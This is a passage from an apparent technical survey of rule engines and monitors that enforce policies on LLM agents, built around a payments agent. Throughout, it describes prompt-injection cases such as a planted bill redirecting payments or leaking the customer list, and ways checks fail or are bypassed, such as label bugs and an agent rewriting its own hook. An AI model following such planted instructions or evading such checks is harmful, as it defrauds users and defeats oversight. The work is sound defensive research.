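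Code like this is easy to get wrong. If the agent proposes two payments at the same moment, both checks may read a total of zero and let 800 euros leave the account. To prevent this, the database has to check the total and reserve the money in one indivisible step, which the code above doesn't ensure. Without the first test, a payment of minus 400 euros would lower the total. If the ledger is down, the function crashes, and the software that called it has to block the payment.

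The function may also work from old information. Kurady and colleagues describe an insurer that must refer customers to a manager if their past losses exceed $250,000. The check runs when the file shows $210,000, a later document adds $75,000, and the check does not run again. A ledger that updates only overnight would defeat R2 in much the same way.

### How CaMeL keeps track of where values came from

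R1 and R3 depend on where a piece of data came from. A hook sees the account number in a payment but can't tell whether the model took it from the user or from a bill, unless other software keeps a record. CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, gets this record by having a model write the whole task as a program. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the design in detail. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, it works as follows:

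1. A privileged model reads the user's request but not the bill. It writes a short program in restricted Python that reads the file, has a second model extract the account and amount, and sends the money.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs this program. It opens the file and attaches a label to the text that records its source and who may read it.
3. The quarantined model reads the bill and fills in the account and the amount. It has no tools, so the planted instruction can't make it call one. At worst, it returns the attacker's account number.
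4. The interpreter stores the two values with labels showing that they came from the file by way of the quarantined model.
5. Before the payment, the interpreter calls a Python policy function with the tool's name, the arguments and their labels. The function sees that the account number doesn't come from the user and refuses.

The planted instruction to email the customer list fails earlier, because the privileged model wrote the program before the interpreter opened the bill, and no step in that program sends an email. If the user's task does involve an email, a policy function can enforce much of R3 by using the labels to check whether the recipient is allowed to read the data.

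The policy function also blocks payment of a legitimate bill from a new supplier, as R1 requires. If the firm wants to allow payments to past payees, the function has to look them up in the transaction history.

### CaMeL's results and later tests

In CaMeL's own 2025 results, as reported by Yu and colleagues, the agent completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks in the headline configuration, compared with 84% without the defence. Across six model configurations, the defence reduced task completion by 3 to 32 percentage points. For some models, no attack succeeded.

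Later tests found a major drawback in the banking setting. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL in that setting with its policy functions switched on and off. Nikolaou and colleagues ran it in all four settings.

| Test | Model | Tasks completed without policies | Tasks completed with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garby and colleagues, bank | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% |
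| Garby and colleagues, bank | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Nikolaou and colleagues, bank | Claude Haiku 4.5 | not tested | 37.5% (6 of 16) |
| Nikolaou and colleagues, all settings | Claude Haiku 4.5 | not tested | 50.5% (49 of 97) |

The bank has only 16 user tasks, so the 95% confidence interval around Garby and colleagues' 37.5% completion rate extends about 27 points either way. Some of the failures in the other test were plans that didn't do what the user asked. Still, both teams found that CaMeL with policies completed well under half of the banking tasks. Garby and colleagues say its restrictions make many of these tasks impossible. For example, an agent can't pay a bill from a file if it isn't allowed to act on data from the file.

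With the policies on, CaMeL blocked the attack in all 588 attacked runs that finished, out of 864 planned. Garby and colleagues also separated the effect of the program from that of the policy functions. In 97 of the bank's 144 cases, the attack needs a tool call that a program written for the user's task wouldn't contain, so writing the program first is usually enough to stop it. In the other 47, the attacker can misuse a call that the task needs. One exception among the 97 came when the user asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file. The privileged model wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file contained, and without policies some attacks succeeded.

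Keeping the labels correct is difficult. Garby and colleagues found that one way of inserting untrusted text into a longer string made CaMeL treat it as trusted. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), 23.1% of attacks that corrupt data got past CaMeL's normal mode, which the researchers attributed to a bug in the implementation. None of the attacks got past its strict mode, which also tracks indirect influence, such as when a secret determines which branch of the program runs.

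Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, on an interpreter that they proved correct with respect to a formal definition of its language. Its planner can mark a particular piece of outside data as trusted in advance, such as the account number in a file that the user wants paid. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks with its checks always on, and across three models it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both of those, the planner had marked data from the file as trusted, and the attacker had replaced the file with a malicious payment request that R1 would block.

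Other researchers have changed the design or applied it in new settings. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) drops the split between planner and executor and uses a programming language's type system to reject unsafe code before it runs. Its system blocked every AgentDojo injection except one, in which the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review that mentioned the attacker's hotel. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate desktop applications. With three models, these agents completed 65 to 68% of 60 tasks in at least one of five attempts. This measure is generous for agents that handle money, because a task counts as completed even if four attempts fail.

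### Checking the whole plan before it runs

In September 2026, Nikolaou and colleagues pointed out that CaMeL's policy functions check each call separately, using its arguments and their labels. They give this as a reason to extend CaMeL. Python does let a function take earlier calls into account, as the one for R2 does by keeping a running total. But a function that runs when the agent proposes a call can't require a different call later.

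CaMeL has an advantage here that an ordinary agent lacks, because the whole program exists before any of it runs. The extension, CaMeLoT, turns the program into a finite set of states, one for each point in the program, with arrows for the possible next steps. It treats a loop as a free choice between another round and leaving the loop. Each state carries facts such as which tool the program calls there and whether an argument comes from an untrusted source. A model checker, a program that explores every path through such a diagram, then tests rules written in temporal logic. One of them is

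$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\text{send\_money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient\_tainted} \lor \text{amount\_tainted})\big).$$

$\mathbf{AG}$ means "in every state on every path", and "tainted" means that the value may come from an untrusted source. The firm could add a rule of its own:

$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\text{read\_bill} \Rightarrow \mathbf{AF}(\text{send\_money} \lor \text{ask\_user})\big)$$

$\mathbf{AF}$ means "at some point on every path", so the agent has to pay each bill it reads or ask the user about it. A monitor that watches the run can't enforce this rule, but a checker that has the plan can reject any plan that might do neither for some bill. The payment may still fail if the bank is offline. When a rule fails, CaMeLoT returns the path that broke it to the privileged model, which tries to repair the program.

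CaMeLoT could express 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies for AgentDojo's tools. The other six depend on facts known only when the program runs, such as who has access to a shared file. In a separate test, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote these plans by hand to break rules that CaMeL can't express, so the result confirms that CaMeLoT works but doesn't show how common such plans are.

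CaMeLoT doesn't help with R2. Its diagram records where an amount came from but not how large it is, so CaMeLoT can't add 400 to 400. The firm would still need the function that runs before each payment.

### Can anyone know what a policy function will do?

For a simple permission file, a solver can show that an edited version allows nothing the old one refused. No tool can do this for every policy written in Python. If a tool could determine whether any given policy function would ever allow a payment to an unknown account, we could use it to determine whether any given program finishes. We would write a policy that runs the program and then allows everything. That policy would allow the forbidden payment if and only if the program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a program finishes.

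This rules out a tool that works for all functions, but individual functions can still be easy to analyse. The function for R2 has no loops and only a few branches, so a careful reader can check every case. Analysis gets harder as policies grow and use more of the language. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) names three features of Python that make analysis difficult even in CaMeL's restricted version: variables that can hold any type of value, errors that change the order of execution, and code that inspects itself. It recommends a smaller language with bounded loops. Some dedicated rule languages give up general computation so that a program can always answer such questions.

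A policy function can also run forever, so the software that calls it has to set a time limit and refuse the payment when the limit expires.

### Proving and testing generated policy code

Many firms would have a language model write these functions from an existing policy document. Someone then has to check whether the code matches the document.

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, use proof. A language model writes a policy function in Python and a contract, which states what must be true before the function runs and what must be true afterwards. The system asks the user about ambiguities and runs generated tests. A verifier called Nagini then tries to prove that the code satisfies the contract for every permitted input, and if the proof fails, the model revises the code or the contract. A contract for R2 could be

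$$\{\, a > 0 \land s \ge 0 \,\}\;\; \text{check} \;\;\{\, \text{allow} \land \neg c \;\Rightarrow\; s + a \le 50{,}000 \,\},$$

where $a$ is the amount in cents, $s$ the day's unconfirmed total and $c$ whether the user confirmed the payment. A proof covers every possible amount, whereas a test covers one. It doesn't show that $s$ is the true total.

On Agent Security Bench, VeriGuard reduced attack success to 0% with all four models tested. An ordinary language model asked to judge the same actions also reached 0%, but agents completed 12 to 23 percentage points more of their tasks under VeriGuard. When the researchers added VeriGuard's parts one at a time, attack success reached 0% before they added the proof, so this benchmark can't show how much the proof contributes. When VeriGuard reported a violation to the agent without blocking the action, 11.9% of attacks succeeded.

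The proof has two weak points. A language model writes the contract, and Miculicich and colleagues say a person has to check that it matches the user's intent. At run time, another model call extracts the function's arguments from the agent's text. If an attacker misleads that model about the recipient, a correct function receives the wrong account. For a payment, the firm can avoid this by reading the account and amount directly from the tool call.

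In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (2025), Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues at IBM use testing instead. Their system, ToolGuard, matches each part of a policy document to the tools it concerns and writes examples of permitted and forbidden requests. It turns the examples into tests, then generates a guard function for each tool and revises the function until it passes the tests or ToolGuard runs out of attempts.

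The guards were scored on 61 separate handwritten tests for the airline policy of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. With GPT-4.1, guards passed 82% of the tests on average when people had matched the policy to the tools, and 75% when a model had done so. The worst guard passed 54%. More of the errors were refusals of permitted requests than approvals of forbidden ones, mostly because faulty code crashed before it reached a decision.

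These results are from 2025, and the models are now old. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a newer model wrote 16 rules for the τ²-bench airline policy in one attempt, and they passed 32 of 33 hand-written tests. The tests were different, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the newer model. ToolGuard has since become part of a product, Langflow, whose *Policies (Beta)* describes a component that generates guards from written policies and stores them for later runs. Reusing stored code matters for review because newly generated code hasn't been reviewed.

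People still do part of the work in the more formal projects. The policies in *LEANGUARD* (2026) are written in the proof language Lean and contain 45 rules for 43 tools in 583 lines. A model drafted the policies, and the researchers reviewed and corrected them by hand.

### Where the check has to run

Even a fully proved function has to meet Anderson's conditions for a reference monitor. Suppose the firm's coding agent can edit the folder that contains the hook's script. If hijacked, it could rewrite the script to return "allow", or remove the hook from the settings. Protecting the script isn't enough. Ma and Schmid (2026) point out in *SecureClaw* that checks on arguments create no real boundary as long as the agent's own software can still reach the interface that performs the action.

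Their design gives that access to a separate program, the executor. The agent first submits a preview of the payment. A trusted gateway adds the identity of the caller and the session, and writes every field that matters in a fixed order. From this text it computes a code

$$h = \text{HMAC}\big(k, \text{Canon}(\rho)\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the complete request, $\text{Canon}$ puts it in the fixed form and $k$ is a secret key that the agent never has. A policy engine approves or refuses this exact code. Before paying, the executor computes the code again from the request it has received, and checks that the approval is recent and unused. If the agent changes the account after approval, the codes no longer match and the executor refuses.

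On AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini, a small older model, SecureClaw reduced attack success from 31.5% to 0.6%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 70% to 61%. The protection ends if an attacker takes over the executor or the gateway.

For R2, the ledger needs the same protection as the function, because an agent that can delete old entries can probably also delete today's, which would lower the total checked against the daily limit. The executor should check that total again just before it pays, since other payments may have gone out after the preview. If a coding agent maintains the firm's payment software, a person should have to approve any change the agent makes to the limit.

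## What do dedicated rule languages and their engines add?

A rule language leaves out most of what makes Python powerful, so the author writes little more than the conditions that allow or forbid an action. Because the language has a fixed definition, the same rules and facts always give the same answer. Most such languages also limit each decision to a finite amount of work, which matters because the agent waits while the check runs. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) points out that a check that might never finish could itself put the agent out of service. For some of these languages, an analysis program can work out what a policy will allow before anyone deploys it.

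### R1 in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source language from Amazon. Each request to its engine names a principal (who is acting), an action and a resource, and carries further facts in a record called the context. The firm could write R1 like this:

```cedar
permit (
  principal == Agent::"payments",
  action == Action::"send_money",
  resource
)
when {
  context.namedByUser.contains(context.recipient) ||
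  context.paidBefore.contains(context.recipient)
};
```

Suppose the planted instruction works on the model, which proposes a payment to XX-9051. The monitor records in the context that the user has named no account and that the firm has previously paid NL-0417 and DE-2290. Neither set contains XX-9051, so the rule doesn't apply. Cedar denies any request that no permit covers, so it denies this payment. If the user later types a plumber's new account number, the monitor adds it to the set of accounts the user has named and the same rule allows the payment, whereas the fixed list in the JSON file would still block it.

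R2 fits a forbid rule, with amounts in cents:

```cedar
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"send_money",
  resource
)
when {
  !context.confirmed &&
  context.unconfirmedToday + context.amount > 50000
};
```

In Cedar, a forbid always overrides a permit, whatever their order in the file, so a broad permit added later can't accidentally lift the daily limit. Cedar returns only allow or deny, so when the limit blocks a request, the surrounding software has to ask the user to confirm it and resubmit it if they do.

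The forbid rule stops working if the ledger is down and the context lacks the day's total. Evaluating the rule then produces an error, and Cedar skips any rule that produces an error. The permit for R1 still applies, so a payment of any size to a known account goes through. The firm can avoid this by putting the limit in the permit's condition, because Cedar denies the request if it skips the permit. It can also have the monitor check each request against a schema and refuse those with missing fields.

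The restrictions help when somebody edits the policy. As with Progent's JSON rules, a solver can check that the edit gives the agent no new permissions. It could also prove that the policy will reject any request to pay an account in neither set. But as *Tether* notes, this kind of analysis covers only single actions. It can't show that the agent never sends more than 500 euros in unconfirmed payments in a day, because that depends on whether the ledger adds up the payments correctly between requests.

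Amazon also sells Cedar enforcement as a service. Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore checks each of an agent's tool calls against Cedar rules at a gateway, before the call reaches the tool. An operator can first run the rules in a mode that only logs the calls the rules would have blocked, which is a good way to find mistakes but doesn't stop attacks.

### How other rule languages differ

Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, an engine that many companies use to control their cloud systems. A Rego rule can search through lists and nested records and use data loaded into the engine. If no rule applies, the result is undefined, so the author has to set the default to deny.

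AgentSpec was designed for agents. Each rule has a trigger, such as a payment call, a predicate to check, and an enforcement action. For R1, the predicate could be "the account is unknown" and the action could be to ask the user. AgentSpec can also stop the run, carry out a substitute action or tell the model to re-examine its plan, though the last option makes compliance depend on the model again. According to Palumbo and colleagues, AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by code agents. However, its predicates are ordinary Python functions, so they are as hard to analyse as other Python code.

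Datalog rules derive new facts from existing ones, and a rule can refer to itself. Plain Datalog can't create new values, so the engine eventually runs out of new facts to derive and stops. For a fixed policy, evaluation time grows at most polynomially with the number of existing facts.

| Language | State | Recursion | Time | What a tool can establish in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | facts supplied with the request | group membership only | compares supplied dates | whether any request gets a different answer under two versions |
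| Rego | the request and data loaded into the engine | a built-in function for reachability in a graph | clock and date functions | results on test cases |
| Datalog | any recorded facts | yes | none built in | that evaluation ends |
| AgentSpec | what its Python predicates read | inside predicates | inside predicates | little about the predicates |

The table shows a trade-off between what a language can express and what a tool can prove about policies written in it. Datalog can express more than Cedar, but no program can decide for every pair of recursive Datalog policies whether they are equivalent. Evaluation of plain Datalog is guaranteed to end, but this guarantee doesn't cover helper functions that an author adds in a general programming language.

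### FORGE and its event graph

Untrusted text can influence an email through any number of intermediate steps, so R3 needs recursion, which Cedar lacks. Palumbo and colleagues built a system for recursive rules. They first circulated it as PCAS in February 2026 and have since revised it and renamed it FORGE.

FORGE records the agent's work as a graph. Each node is an event, such as a message, a proposed tool call or a tool result, and an arrow between two events means that the first may have influenced the second. When a model produces a message, FORGE draws an arrow to it from every message in the model's input, because nobody can tell which ones the model used. Arrows also connect events from different agents, so if one agent reads the bill and sends a summary to a second, the graph connects the bill to anything the second does with the summary. Separate logs for each agent would lose that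 connection.

For a proposed action $a$, let $\text{deps}(a)$ be the events it directly depends on. FORGE evaluates the policy against everything from which arrows lead to those events:

$$\text{slice}(a, G) = G\big[\{u \mid \exists d \in \text{deps}(a),\; u \rightsquigarrow d \text{ or } u = d\}\big]$$

Here $G$ is the graph so far, and $u \rightsquigarrow d$ means a path of arrows leads from $u$ to $d$. Brackets after $G$ mean the part of the graph made of the events inside them.

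The firm could write R3 as follows. The sign ":-" means "if", and a comma means "and".

```
Untrusted(e) :- ToolResult(e, "read_file", f), FromOutside(f).
Untrusted(e) :- Edge(d, e), Untrusted(d).

Customer(e)  :- ToolResult(e, "read_customers", f).
Customer(e)  :- Edge(d, e), Customer(d).

Denied(a)    :- Actions(a), EmailsOutside(a), Current(e),
                Untrusted(e), Customer(e).
```

The second rule is recursive. It marks an event as untrusted if any event that influenced it is untrusted. The fourth rule does the same for customer data.

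Suppose the bill tells the agent to email the customer list to an outside address, and the agent obeys. The user's request is event e1 and the contents of the bill are e2. The model then asks for the customer list (e3), receives it (e4) and produces a message proposing the email (e5). The email itself is the proposed action a. The engine derives the denial in seven steps:

| Step | Facts used | New fact |
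|---|---|---|
| 1 | e2 is the contents of a file from outside | Untrusted(e2) |
| 2 | Edge(e2, e3), Untrusted(e2) | Untrusted(e3) |
| 3 | Edge(e3, e4), Untrusted(e3) | Untrusted(e4) |
| 4 | e4 is the result of reading customer records | Customer(e4) |
| 5 | Edge(e4, e5), Untrusted(e4) | Untrusted(e5) |
| 6 | Edge(e4, e5), Customer(e4) | Customer(e5) |
| 7 | a emails an outside address, the current event is e5, Untrusted(e5), Customer(e5) | Denied(a) |

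FORGE's final rule authorises an action only if an authenticated agent proposed it, some rule allows it and no rule denies it. A rule denies the email, so FORGE doesn't authorise it even if another rule allows all emails. FORGE then returns the reason to the agent, with a suggestion if the policy's author wrote one.

Rego's reachability function would also be enough for this version of R3. Recursive rules become more useful when the firm wants exceptions, such as ending untrusted influence at an event a person has reviewed. One of FORGE's test policies follows dependencies only within a single agent, so that one agent can't use another's approval.

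FORGE tracks influence by event, so it is less precise than CaMeL, which labels individual values. Once the bill is in the model's input, every later message by that model counts as influenced by the bill. If the agent had also looked at customer records, R3 would block an email telling the supplier that the firm has paid. A new request from the user in the same conversation doesn't clear this state, because FORGE by convention records each user message as depending on the last message the user saw. The arrows also don't show whether an account number in a payment came from the user or from the bill, so R1 can't rely on them and has to compare the number with what the user typed.

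### The two assumptions behind FORGE's guarantee

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that no action the policy forbids will run if two assumptions hold. The first is complete mediation, Anderson's requirement that every action pass through the monitor. FORGE wraps the functions that carry out tool calls in several agent frameworks and the request functions of two Python libraries for web traffic. If the firm's payment tool made a hidden request through a third library, somebody would have to add a wrapper for that library.

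The second assumption, faithful observation, is that the graph contains the events and arrows the rules need. This can fail because FORGE's policy engine runs several workers, each with its own copy of the graph, so a worker might check the email before its copy includes the bill. To prevent this, FORGE numbers the updates, and a worker waits to check a request until its copy has reached the number attached to that request. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that a gap remains when a function starts several tasks at once and FORGE doesn't record their messages separately.

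Influence can also travel through memory. In one case study, the agent OpenClaw serves several people, who have separate transcripts but share the agent's long-term memory. If one person's health details pass through that memory into another person's session and the graph has no arrow for that transfer, a rule about those details will not match.

### What FORGE's tests found

The results vary a lot with the task:

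| Test | Measure | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of a secret file, GPT-4.1-mini | successful attacks | 5 of 5 | 0 of 15 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | attack success rate | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | benign utility | 83.7% | 62.5% |
| τ²-bench, airline | task success | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| τ²-bench, retail | task success | 86.3% | 87.4% |

In the first test, an agent with access to files and email read a document containing a planted instruction, supposedly approved by executives, to send secret merger plans to an outsider. A prompt telling the agent not to leak data failed in all five trials. Palumbo and colleagues then tried three enforced policies, five times each. One resembled the R3 rule above. The other two used clearance levels, which stop an agent from reading files above its level or emailing people below it. No attack succeeded, and in every trial the agent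 still completed a legitimate task, which was to email a report summary to a colleague.

Five trials of a single attack on a small, old model are weak evidence of how often prompts fail in general. The zero with FORGE is more informative because it follows from the rules. With the highest clearance, the agent read the merger plans and tried to email them eight times, and FORGE blocked every attempt.

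On AgentDojo, FORGE prevented about 94% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but the agent also completed a quarter fewer ordinary tasks. The runs with and without FORGE both repeated the user's request after untrusted text, so the 14.1% attack success rate without FORGE already reflects a prompt defence. For a payments agent, the lost tasks would probably be acceptable if the agent asked the user how to proceed, but much less so if it left bills unpaid.

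Enforcement did not lower the average score on τ²-bench, although Gemini's airline score fell slightly. The agent had the written policy in its prompt both with and without enforcement. Refusals that included an explanation seem to have helped the agent correct itself.

The first version of the paper has a more striking headline, a rise in compliance from 48% to 93%, where compliance means the share of runs that completed the task. It used a different set of six tasks, chosen because they tend to provoke violations. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each attempted every task five times with enforcement and five times without, for 90 runs in each condition. The agents with enforcement did not get the written policy. None of their runs broke the encoded rules, so the remaining 7% failed for other reasons. GPT-5.2 did worse with enforcement on one task, booking a flight, which it completed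 in two of five runs instead of four. Palumbo and colleagues attribute the failures to reasoning errors such as a forgotten passenger, but there are too few runs to tell whether removing the written policy contributed.

The same version includes a team of agents that assesses drug side effects and must register before querying a US government database. With the rule only in their prompts, the agents made 42 unauthorised queries. Enforcement blocked such queries, and the number of correct assessments rose from 14 to 15 out of 15.

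### Rules about time

FORGE's Datalog has no built-in notion of time. The firm could store a timestamp with each payment and write rules to compare them, but Palumbo and colleagues would prefer operators that make deadlines and rate limits part of the language. Temporal logics have these operators. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) proposes one called metric first-order temporal logic, with an existing monitor, MonPoly, to evaluate it. The paper tests this on recorded material from AgentDojo and a second benchmark, without running an agent. Its example is a rule that any irreversible action on an object needs an earlier approval for that object. A version for large payments could be

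$$\forall r, m:\; \text{pay}(r, m) \land m > 500 \;\Rightarrow\; \blacklozenge_{\le 30\,\text{min}}\, \text{confirm}(r, m),$$

where $\blacklozenge_{\le 30\,\text{min}}$ means "at some point in the last 30 minutes". This requires a confirmation of the same account $r$ and amount $m$, but one confirmation would cover any number of identical payments in that half hour. The operator "since" closes the gap. If the monitor evaluates

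$$\neg\,\text{pay}(r, m)\;\; \mathsf{S}\;\; \text{confirm}(r, m)$$

on the history before the proposed payment, the condition holds only if the user confirmed this payment and no identical one has gone out since.

*LEANGUARD* has this operator, along with "previous" and "once", and can limit each to a time window or to events about one customer or order. A policy has three kinds of rules. A call needs at least one satisfied permit, must meet every requirement that applies, and must not match any forbid. The evaluation must also finish without an error:

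$$\text{allow} \iff \bigvee_{p} p \;\land\; \bigwedge_{r} r \;\land\; \bigwedge_{f} \neg f \;\land\; \text{no errors}$$

The last condition avoids the problem in the Cedar rule for R2. LEANGUARD distinguishes an error from a false condition and blocks the call if an error occurs. Suppose a rule allows a payment if the account is not on a list of known fraudsters, and the list is unavailable. If the engine treated the failed lookup as "false", the "not" would turn it into "true" and the payment would go through.

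It also reserves a call in the history before running it. If the bank's reply gets lost and the agent assumes the payment failed, it still can't pay the same bill again.

An engine can have bugs of its own, so LEANGUARD includes a proof, checked in the proof language Lean, that for every possible history its evaluator allows a call exactly when the policy's mathematical definition does. The proof rules out a large class of engine bugs, but not wrong rules or an inaccurate history.

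The tests used five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. On τ²-bench, each model ran 278 tasks without a guard, with LEANGUARD refusing forbidden calls without explanation, and with LEANGUARD explaining which rule the call had broken. Without a guard, the agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data, in 28 of 1,390 runs, and with LEANGUARD they carried out none. Task success fell from 72.7% without a guard to 68.9% with unexplained refusals and 70.9% with explained ones, though the smaller drop could be due to chance. LEANGUARD stopped 1,702 calls, but about a third of these were invalid calls, such as attempts to use tools on the customer's own phone, so the total overstates the harm it prevented.

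Agents rarely recovered from a refusal. They met the missing condition and repeated the call successfully for 5.5% of refused actions when given no explanation and 9.1% when given one. The researchers therefore had Lean look for a nearby call that the policy allows. It found one for 88 of 252 refusals caused by an argument, usually within a few milliseconds, and most of these calls sent a refund to the original payment method instead. They ran this search on recorded conversations, so no agent received the corrected calls. I would not use this search to choose the recipient of a payment, because a permitted account may still be the wrong one.

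### Proofs about a whole run

LEANGUARD's proof covers each decision separately. For agents that use a command line, *Tether* adds proofs about what can happen over a run of any length. Its rule language is also part of Lean. Every file has a label, such as Public or Secret, and the label moves with the data.

In its running example, an agent may upload status reports but must not upload the company's inventory:

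1. The agent uploads a report labelled Public, and the monitor allows it.
2. It copies the inventory, labelled Sensitive, over the report. The monitor allows this too, but the report's label becomes Sensitive.
3. It repeats the upload command from the first step, and the monitor refuses.

Copying the inventory through several temporary files doesn't remove the label, since each copy gets it too. Dogwood, Amazon's extension of Cedar that adds rules about earlier tool calls, logs events but doesn't label files. According to *Tether*, a Dogwood rule can therefore follow data only over a fixed number of steps.

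One of the properties proved for Tether's test policy is that secret data never reaches the agent's model. The core of the argument is short. The labels run from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret, and $T$ is the highest confidentiality label the model has seen so far. Reading a file $r$ with label $\sigma(r)$ changes it to

$$T' = T \sqcup \sigma(r),$$

where $\sqcup$ picks the higher of the two. The run starts with $T$ at Sensitive or below. The policy allows reading only when $\sigma(r)$ is also Sensitive or below, so $T'$ can't be Secret. Receiving data from the network works the same way, and no other action changes $T$. By induction, $T$ never becomes Secret, however many steps the agent takes. Lean has checked seven properties like this one, some of them considerably harder to prove. One is that the agent can't gain administrator rights after seeing sensitive or untrusted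 data. A language model helped to find the proofs, which is safe because Lean checks every step.

These proofs cover the reads, copies and uploads that Tether infers from a command's system calls, which it records while the command runs in a disposable copy of the file system. If Tether misses a copy operation, the label doesn't carry over to the copied data, and the proof no longer applies to what happened.

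On two benchmarks for coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 recorded attacks within its scope and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. That scope excludes runs that needed a judgement about content, such as whether a permitted code change was malicious. By the paper's own count, these made up 28.2% of the runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other. It also excludes many runs that used background processes or databases, which Tether can block but can't yet follow in detail. The researchers also refined the policy by running it on benchmark recordings, so I expect somewhat worse results on new recordings.

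### What the firm has to supply

Writing the rules takes skill and time. *Tether* reports that the security community took about five years to produce practical policies for SELinux, a system of mandatory access rules for Linux. The paper's own test policy has 24 rules plus lists of exceptions. R1 and R2 need only a few lines of Cedar, but somebody at the firm still has to know what happens when a rule produces an error.

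Supplying an engine with correct facts can be harder than writing its rules. *LEANGUARD* needed reviewed descriptions of 199 tools for its tests on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. In its customer-service tests, a separate model call simulated the screen on which customers confirm changes and sometimes produced wrong confirmations. One of FORGE's airline rules forbids cancelling a booking when the customer's reason is that they made it by accident. To apply this rule, a helper function has to extract the reason from the conversation, even if the customer later rephrases it. The agents passed all 30 enforced runs of the two cancellation tasks, but if the helper had extracted the wrong reason, the engine would have applied the rule correctly to a false fact.

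A policy can also prevent attacks by blocking most of an agent's legitimate work. On DTap, LEANGUARD reduced the success of direct attacks, which appear in the user's own messages, from 57.9% to 5.9%, and of indirect injections from 22.3% to 3.8%. But benign task success fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the agents were allowed to read data but not change it. The telecom tasks are a fairer test of the engine because they rarely require changes. On those tasks, direct attack success fell from 55.1% to 2.4% while benign success stayed at about 75%.

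When attacks are rare, even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate stops many harmless tasks for each attack. If one in 10,000 tasks given to the firm's agent contains an attack, a monitor with Tether's false-alarm rate of 4.7% would stop about 470 harmless tasks for every real attack. In 57 of Tether's 74 false alarms, the agent had edited a protected file or contacted an outside host when the task didn't call for it, so asking the user would have been reasonable. Most of the others came from searches that opened every file in a folder, including secret ones whose contents the agent may never have used.

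## What goes wrong when a written policy is translated into rules?

Most firms already have their policies in prose, in a staff handbook, a compliance manual or a system prompt. A rule engine can't enforce prose, so someone has to translate it into conditions that a program can evaluate. Several recent systems use a language model to do this. The engine then applies the resulting rules exactly, including any that don't match the original policy.

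### What a correct translation would be

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a criterion called mutual entailment. The prose policy $N$ and the formal policy $P$ must give the same decision on every action, in every state the system can reach:

$$N(s, a) = P(s, a) \quad \text{for every reachable state } s \text{ and every action } a.$$

The translation $P$ can allow something that $N$ forbids, which lets a mistake or an attack through, or forbid something that $N$ allows, which stops the agent from doing its job. Rules that a language model wrote for AgentSpec, the rule language with Python predicates, are a 2025 example of both errors. Yu and colleagues report that the rules had a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96% on embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated space. If these terms have their usual meaning, about one alarm in 22 was false, and the rules missed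 29% of the cases they should have caught.

No program can check the equation directly, because $N$ isn't a function until somebody has interpreted it. For example, R1 allows payments to accounts the user has "already paid", but it's unclear whether a payment from ten years ago counts, or one that the bank later reversed. A language model could compare the prose with the rules, but its answer would be another interpretation and could be wrong.

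The paper divides the difficulty into three open problems. The first is grounding, because the rules need named conditions with fixed meanings and the prose rarely defines them. The second is whether restricting how people write the prose or the rules could make comparing the two reliable enough. The third is building a translator that has a known bound on how far its rules can diverge from the prose and can handle instructions that change during a task.

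Grounding can go wrong even for a rule as simple as R1. Yu and colleagues wrote a banking policy that allows payments to any recipient in the account's transaction history. This sounds like R1, but the history also contains incoming payments, so an attacker who sends the firm one cent might become a known counterparty and then collect 400 euros. Yu and colleagues mention this risk. Their tests don't cover it because AgentDojo's attackers can edit text in existing records but can't create new ones.

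### How NOMOS compiles a policy

NOMOS, which Yu and colleagues described in October 2026, translates a policy document into rules in four passes:

1. Ordinary code splits the document into clauses and records the section each came from.
2. A language model, gemma-4-26B, turns each clause into candidate rules. It does this five times, because its answers vary.
3. Ordinary code checks each candidate against the descriptions of the agent's tools, and repairs or rejects faulty ones. It keeps a rule only if a majority of the five attempts produced it.
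4. Ordinary code writes out the remaining rules, each with the sentence it came from, and a report of every repair and rejection.

In the second pass, the model can only complete the phrase "block when" with a condition from a fixed list and name the tools to block. When Yu and colleagues let the model write rules freely, it sometimes reversed a rule and blocked the permitted case. They say this error disappeared with the fixed list.

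People still do much of the grounding. For the three customer-service settings of τ²-bench, people prepared 34 conditions, each with code to evaluate it. Two tables record which tools can satisfy each condition and which arguments it reads. The model only chooses among these conditions, so a requirement can't become a rule unless a condition expresses it.

A compiled rule either forbids a call while its condition holds or blocks the call until its condition holds. If a fact is missing, only the second type blocks the call, so NOMOS uses it for confirmations and authorisations.

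While the agent works, a program that Yu and colleagues call the gate checks each tool call against the rules. It uses only facts from fields in tool results and the user's messages. If the agent writes that the user has approved a payment, the gate ignores this, whether the agent made it up or copied it from a planted instruction. The gate doesn't call a language model, and each decision takes a few microseconds.

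### Rules that can't work

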